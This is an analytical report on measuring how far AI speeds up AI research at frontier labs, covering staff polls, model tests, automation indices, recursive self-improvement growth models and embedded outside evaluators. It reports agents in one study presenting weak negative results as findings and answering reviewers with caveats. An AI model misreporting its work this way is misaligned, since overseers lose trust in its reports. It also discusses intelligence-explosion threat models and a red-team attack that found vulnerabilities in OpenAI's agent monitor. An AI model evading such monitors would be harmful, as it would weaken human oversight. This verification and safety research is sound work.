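Better questions would make polls somewhat more informative. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. Median estimates were 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR (2026) had expected a gap like this because people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much, such as building a dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

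In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

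### Testing the models

A developer can measure the speedup without relying on self-reports by giving every new model the same task. Anthropic gives each model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

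The task stays the same, so it allows a fair comparison between models. But the size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. A developer has presumably already removed most of the waste from the code for its biggest runs. The task also has a single number to improve, which a model can measure after each change.

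METR's time horizons cover a wider range of work. METR measures how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, then reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For software tasks, this was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. This shows that models are improving faster, but not why. More compute, or better training methods that people thought of, could produce the same curve. METR is also running out of tasks, so it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

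Neither measure is very informative about judgement, which Anthropic considers the main thing its staff still do better than Claude. To test it, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

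The researcher had gone wrong at all 129 moments. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are typical of the two kinds of moment, a model would beat researchers more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than about 68% of moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is progress on a hard set of cases, but it does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works with.

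None of these tests required a model to take an open research question from start to finish. Anthropic's agents came closer in the April experiment on weak supervisors, though they had a score to improve. Peer review is a weak test of this ability, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

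Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

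The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed much the same directions as the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets, concluded from weak negative results that the ideas were false, and presented this as a finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. Automated reviewers raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

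The result covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the result fits Anthropic's own account that Claude is excellent at running experiments and much weaker at choosing them. A verifier who used only automatically scored tasks would not detect that weakness or notice when it disappeared.

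### Recording who does the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examines Slack messages and other internal records and rates the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and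 none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a new model rated the same work as AI-led more often than the last model did, the index would rise without any change in the work. Written records may also miss decisions that researchers make in conversation. Anthropic's figures for success in coding sessions have the same weakness as the ratings, because a Claude model judged the sessions. They show Claude succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

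In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeeded, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

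Other figures in OpenAI's report measure how much its staff use AI. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. Both figures include agents' work that leads nowhere. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had grown significantly too.

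OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. This is consistent with people still setting the direction, but the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a one-line decision can end an experiment that took thousands of lines of code.

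### From faster tasks to faster progress

Under Amdahl's law, as in the earlier example, AI that did 80% of the work ten times faster would make the whole only about 3.6 times faster. By the same law, Anthropic's index reveals little about speed, because it shows who does the work but not how long the work takes. If Claude instantly did the 26% of work that it leads and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as fast. If it instantly did all the work at AL3 or above, which is about 90%, research would go about ten times as fast.

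Research also needs compute for experiments, and faster researchers do not get more chips. A simple way to allow for this is

progress = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*).

If labour and compute matter equally, *a* is one half, and four times the labour with the same compute gives twice the progress. The 3.6-fold gain in the Amdahl example, which came from a tenfold gain on most of the tasks, would give 1.9 times the progress. Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that *a* could be about 0.55, in which case doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour.

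The table applies both values to the estimates of how much AI has raised researchers' output at Anthropic.

| Estimate of researchers' output | Times as much output | Times as much progress, *a* = 0.5 | Times as much progress, *a* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's best guess | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Eightfold code, taken at face value | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| March 2026 poll | 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| October 2026 polls | 12 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

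These estimates come from one company within about seven months. Better models explain some of the spread, but most of it comes from the choice of method. In the first half of 2026, a developer that wanted to stay below a twofold limit could have cited the estimate based on its code, and a rival that wanted to trigger a pause could have cited the one based on the poll. The value of *a* is also a guess. If it were 0.4, four times the labour would give only 1.7 times the progress.

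### Anthropic's twofold threshold

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it watches for a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". It concluded that it was well short of this, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. Kwa notes that Anthropic had not published its method. He does not think the conclusion contradicts his own figures, because researchers can produce 2.8 times as much while progress is only 1.77 times as fast.

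"AI-attributable" progress excludes any progress that comes from buying more chips. Kwa finds this alarming because the risk depends on the total pace. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI multiplied researchers' output by 3.5, AI would double the pace of progress and the added compute would multiply it by about another 2.5. Progress would be about five times as fast as before when the company reached its threshold.

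Anthropic's more recent estimates are higher. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR estimated about 1.9 in an assessment inside the company that included newer, unreleased models.

These last two figures come from a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The acceleration is the rate at which scores have risen since October 2025, divided by the earlier rate. Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by Epoch AI. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

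The index is better than polls and code counts in one respect, which is that it measures the models the research produces. But it covers tasks that are easy to check, and it cannot separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed after October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 lowers the speedup from 1.9 to about 1.7 times the earlier pace. However, researchers were already using AI during the earlier period. If it made them 20% faster then, the speedup over no AI would be 1.7 × 1.2, or slightly more than 2. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 before any adjustment for AI's share.

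Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy describes as "dramatic acceleration". A pause agreement that used a twofold threshold would have to specify the comparison period, the tests, the treatment of unreleased models and the number of months that count as "sustained". These terms would have to be set before the scores are known, because afterwards everyone could work out which choices would trigger a pause.

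### What a verifier should ask for

Code counts and staff polls are cheap, and a sudden jump in either might be worth investigating. But a verifier who wants to estimate AI-attributable acceleration needs at least the following:

1. Test scores for every large model the developer has trained, whether or not it released them, with the date on which each finished training. The scores show whether models are improving faster.
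2. Monthly totals of the compute used for training and for experiments. Without them, a verifier can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra chips. Anthropic has published how it divided its research compute between safety and other work, but only for one week in July.
3. A random sample of research tasks, with the human hours spent on each, the number of times somebody had to intervene, and whether the developer used the result. People from outside the company should rate part of the sample, to find out whether the developer's own models rate it fairly.
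4. A trial in which some teams work for several weeks with an older model, or with none. This is the only item on the list that directly compares research with and without the latest AI.

Developers could produce comparable test scores now if an outside body held the tests and ran them in the same way on every developer's models. They could also agree on a common unit for compute, though they would need a shared rule for what counts as an experiment. The task samples are further from being comparable. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale of automation and OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of tasks, so the two companies could combine the scale and the list. They would still have to agree on which records to examine and who rates them.

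The trial would be the hardest to arrange, because a developer in a race would have to slow down some of its own teams. METR's experience also suggests that the company should assign whole teams instead of asking for volunteers, who can avoid the tasks on which AI would help most. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period allows an easier but weaker test. Its researchers can't use a new model for capability work during the wait, so an evaluator could compare their output before and after they get access. This would measure how much the new model helps compared with the previous one, not compared with having no AI.

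A trial with about 50 developers might be just large enough to distinguish AI that makes work 1.5 times as fast from AI that makes it twice as fast. The first reduces the time work takes by 33% and the second by 50%, and METR's interval with 47 new developers extended roughly 12 percentage points either side of its estimate. The verifier would still have to estimate how much this speeds up research progress, which depends on how much compute the researchers have and how much they need.

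## Working out whether the speed-up feeds itself

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thezvi gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. AI tools could have raised the pace once, in which case it will level off or fall as the easier discoveries run out. Or the speed-up could feed itself, with faster research producing better models that speed up research by more than the last ones did. The difference matters for a pause because each month of undetected cheating would yield about the same amount of progress after a one-off gain, but more than the month before in a self-sustaining loop.

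A developer cannot tell from its current pace of progress whether the speed-up feeds itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. If the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, their effects die away. A developer can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. It can also progress very fast without passing 1, for example by buying a lot of chips.

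### The growth equation

Economists describe the loop with an equation for software efficiency, *A*. If a developer can reach last year's capability with a third of the training compute, *A* has tripled. Its growth rate is proportional to

*R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here *R* is research effort. The exponent λ measures the returns to that effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and at lower values some of the extra effort duplicates other work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general.

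Suppose λ = 1, β = 1.25, and a new tool doubles research effort, which then stays constant. The speed-up is a one-off, because the growth rate of *A* doubles at once but returns to its old level by the time *A* has risen by 74%. If *A* had been on course to triple in a year before the tool arrived, that return takes a little over four months.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

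With λ = 1, an *r* of 1.2 means β is 0.83. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or 1.12, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. An *r* of 0.8 means β is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 19% more time than the last. The gap between the two cases becomes large after ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
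|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 months |

If the doublings at *r* = 1.2 kept getting shorter forever, an infinite number of them would fit into just over nine months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than such models imply, because they neglect the time each round of improvement takes. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a developer always needs several weeks to train a model and put it to work, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite. A mandatory waiting period would lengthen each round.

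An *r* below 1 is not necessarily safe. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, an anonymous blog post, describes a model in which AI takes over all AI research while *r* is 0.7 and compute stays fixed. The first year still brings 3.5 years' worth of progress. A verifier who found that the speed-up was fading would therefore still need to find out how large the initial jump was.

### What past progress implies about *r*

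If *A* has grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort (both as logarithms). Ideas seem to get harder to find in software, as they do in farming and semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI and by Forethought, a research organisation that has studied whether AI could set off an explosion through software improvements alone. Both conclude from historical data that software progress would not accelerate without AI or some other feedback adding to research effort.

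Whether *r* is above or below 1 is much less clear. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that improvements in pretraining alone cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. An estimate Epoch AI published in 2026 puts the improvement from all stages of training at tenfold a year. Staff numbers at frontier developers have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, *r* is exactly 1. If efficiency grows tenfold and effort doubles, *r* is 3.3. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate pretraining progress at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models. At that rate, if effort grew as fast as the stock of chips, *r* would be about 0.8.

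Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two things that the equation combines. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does. In his model, the loop sustains itself only if both improve quickly, and neither can make up for the other. He thinks capability is probably improving fast enough but finds efficiency borderline. The loop sustains itself in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result.

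### Whether compute for experiments limits the loop

The case above assumed that research effort consists only of labour. If it also includes compute for experiments, with the earlier weights of *a* for labour and 1 − *a* for compute, research effort on fixed chips grows in proportion to *A*^*a* instead of *A*, and the condition becomes *a* × *r* > 1. If labour and compute matter equally, *r* must exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If developers divide their money efficiently, *a* is also about a third, and *r* must exceed 3.

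Even this formula may be too generous, because it lets extra labour compensate for missing compute without limit. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which the formula sets at 1. If labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double research effort on the same chips. The ceiling rises to 16 times the original effort at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. The elasticity could therefore decide the dispute, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their findings were inconclusive.

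People who expect compute to be a bottleneck can cite how much of it developers use for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also find that pretraining methods have improved faster for large models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). If the best new ideas help only in very large training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually lack the compute to test them.

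Another explanation for that difference, which Cunningham and colleagues take seriously, is that developers have looked for methods that use more compute because they have had more of it each year. With a fixed supply, people or AI systems might look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Better methods could also make each experiment need less compute, in which case the same chips could run more experiments as *A* grew.

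Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that the supply of chips will grow if AI raises economic output, because some of the extra money will go into more research. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but that is a big condition. The argument applies less to a pause, because an agreement could limit the purchase of new chips.

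The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, according to thezvi, observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against a tight compute limit at present, but Anthropic has been adding chips, so nobody has seen what would happen without them. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other evidence.

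### The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues

The basic equation assumes that software which is 1% more efficient adds 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, replace this assumption with two links that somebody could measure. Better software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1.

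Some researchers set the return to research, *r*, at 1, reasoning that software efficiency, staff and compute for experiments have all roughly tripled each year.

To estimate how software efficiency affects capability, they use Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, the ECI score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute (about 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm). They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

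Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if adopting Claude Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 release that scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. This is below 15%, and multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56. On this estimate, the loop would have to become about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

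Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the calculation mixes two models. The fourfold gain is also only in people's output. If compute makes up half of research effort, the overall gain is twofold, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

Other choices give a higher answer. The table repeats the calculation for each published estimate of algorithmic progress, with the same tripling of research effort and fourfold gain.

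| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

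The highest estimate implies that the loop already sustains itself. The two estimates that cover all stages of training differ by almost a factor of three and lead to opposite conclusions.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI went from helping little or not at all to helping a lot. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added more than 17%, which is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests AI has become much more valuable in research. But it also means research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, which would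 lower *r* unless software progress has sped up to match.

A loop that passes 1 may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of training and is then held up by another, much as in Amdahl's law. AI might also improve quickly at easily checked tasks, such as mathematics and software, without improving much elsewhere. An index built from checkable tests would not distinguish this from general acceleration.

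In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is best read as evidence that the loop was probably not sustaining itself over the period it covers, and it provides much less assurance about the next model.

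### A million more researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, are more worried. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, and Chan and colleagues argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions, because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. They believe preliminary evidence suggests that this extra labour could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of progress into months or less. They do not treat this as certain, and InfoCom reports that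 they name hardware limits as something that could slow or prevent an explosion.

This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. Full automation would change the numbers in the equation by an amount that depends on λ and on compute. If compute is no constraint, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast when λ = 1, but 32 times as fast when λ is one half. If λ is one half and compute for experiments has half the weight and does not grow, progress is less than six times as fast.

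The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop is close to sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger, and argues that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. Two cautious assumptions bring the calculation above close to his lower figure. If researchers produce 2.5 times as much with AI, as Kwa estimates, and compute has half the weight, the loop's strength is about 0.19, and it would have to be 5.4 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between Naam and Cunningham and colleagues is therefore about as large as their uncertain inputs would lead one to expect.

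In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam addresses the copying argument. He finds that running more agents in parallel lets a developer solve more problems at once but helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data.

METR has some evidence from a narrower setting. Volunteers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, and have made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that each further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The models found some cheap improvements, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress levelled off after the first few thousand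 dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Better models may find harder improvements, so a verifier would have to repeat the test with each new model.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to remain the bottleneck. He argues that AI can take over any work that somebody can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet have sped up only moderately. If he is right, the feedback loop will stop strengthening short of full automation. But a developer could also deliberately remove people from the process, so a verifier should watch for that as well as for changes in the measurements.

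### What a verifier would need from inside a developer

Most of the missing numbers are in developers' own records. In addition to the data for measuring the present speed-up, which include a trial of teams with older models, a verifier would need the following to estimate *r* and the strength of the loop:

1. The compute used to train each model since 2024, including reinforcement learning, and the results of training models of several sizes with old and new methods. These give the growth of *A*, and show whether the new methods work only at large scale.
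2. Yearly spending on researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, with the price and quantity of each. The growth of research effort is the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of spending.
3. A trial that gives teams different amounts of labour and compute, to find out how well one replaces the other.

Almost no information about spending on AI researchers is public. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from almost nothing in February to $600. He guesses that the steep rise after July dates from when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart does not show total spending, how much of it went to research, or how it compares with spending on experiments.

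The trial of teams with older and newer models could also show how much each index point adds to researchers' output, if the models are far enough apart on the index. With models one point apart, a verifier would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, which no trial of a realistic size could do. With models five points apart, the gains would be about 54% and 101%. A trial with 50 developers might just detect that difference, though it would measure people's speed and not the whole of research effort.

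The trial of labour and compute would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could vary the amount of AI labour instead of reassigning people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers could be as wrong about this as the developers in METR's study were about their own speed, so their answers would be a starting point at best.

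Even with full access, a verifier could estimate *r* only roughly. If the best estimate is 1, but the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort could each be off by 20%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5. At the low end, each doubling of software efficiency takes 41% longer than the last, and at the high end it takes 21% less time. The method also assumes steady growth in the past, and that assumption fails when AI begins to change the pace.

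Many of these errors would stay roughly the same from one quarter to the next if the verifier kept the same method. A measured rise in the loop's strength from 0.3 to 0.6 would therefore be more reliable than either number. A pause agreement could use such a rise to trigger closer inspection, because proof that the loop had passed 1 might arrive only after the acceleration had begun.

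## Letting outsiders check a developer's claims

Developers hold the records that would show how strong the feedback loop has become. If a pause depended on those records, each developer would have a reason to interpret them in its own favour, so an outsider would have to read them too. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent assessors, called embedded evaluators, do this from inside each developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic brought in a team of six from METR the next month. Other METR staff were already examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and their report of 5 November is the best example so far of what an outside check can establish.

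### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs access to the system the developer actually uses. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. Although the institute has ample expertise and government backing, the public still had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the weakness was fixed.

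Access to staff also matters, because internal data are easy to misread. According to thezvi, METR changed its mind several times about what might hold Anthropic back as it received more detailed information. The assessor must also be expert enough to know which records to request and to challenge the developer's reading of them. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on the results. METR believed they knew as much about measuring the acceleration as anyone at the company, so a less expert team might have adopted their view.

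Finally, the assessor must be independent and free to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw chain of thought, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging post. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. They do this less well if the company controls which findings become public.

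### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement for outside evaluators on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their work, but they may object to the redactions in public. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also receive access close to an employee's. METR is the only organisation in this tier.

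Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR will publish its own judgements of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these judgements, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If it does, METR can describe what kind of information is missing and dispute the redaction, without revealing the information itself.

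The restricted categories are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reports differ on whether METR is barred from seeing this material or only from publishing it. One CNA article describes it as off limits, but according to UA.News and an earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can remove it from publications. The difference matters most for architecture, since an evaluator who can't see a model's design may be unable to tell where a jump in efficiency came from. The exception for legally privileged information is risky either way, because a company that has its lawyers investigate an incident may be able to keep much of the investigation privileged.

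### METR's conditions and OpenAI's promise

METR had published its own conditions the day before. It wants developers to let reviewers interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

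Anthropic's terms largely meet the condition on redactions. Neither CNA nor UA.News mentions a publication deadline or a guarantee that interviews will be private. A deadline would be useful because outside checks can lag well behind the models. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, according to the dates in The Indian Express, so a pause that depended on METR's published finding would have started too late to prevent their training.

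OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators in a similar way, and both companies have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. But METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications that runs to 5 November, includes no report by a team embedded at OpenAI. The closest item is a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that these concerned the system as it was on or before 21 July, before Amodei made his proposal. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

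### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's study of research acceleration ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. It had not expected to find much. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

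Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of its training methods, and figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys, documents on what AI had contributed to research, and a private version of the August risk report. It interviewed about 15 employees on agreed topics, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data because it considered the data too sensitive.

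Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these made a lasting acceleration in progress more plausible. As thezvi points out, anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR learned when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place these models on the same timeline as the public ones. However, METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so it would have had little chance of noticing if a flawed test had inflated one of Anthropic's scores.

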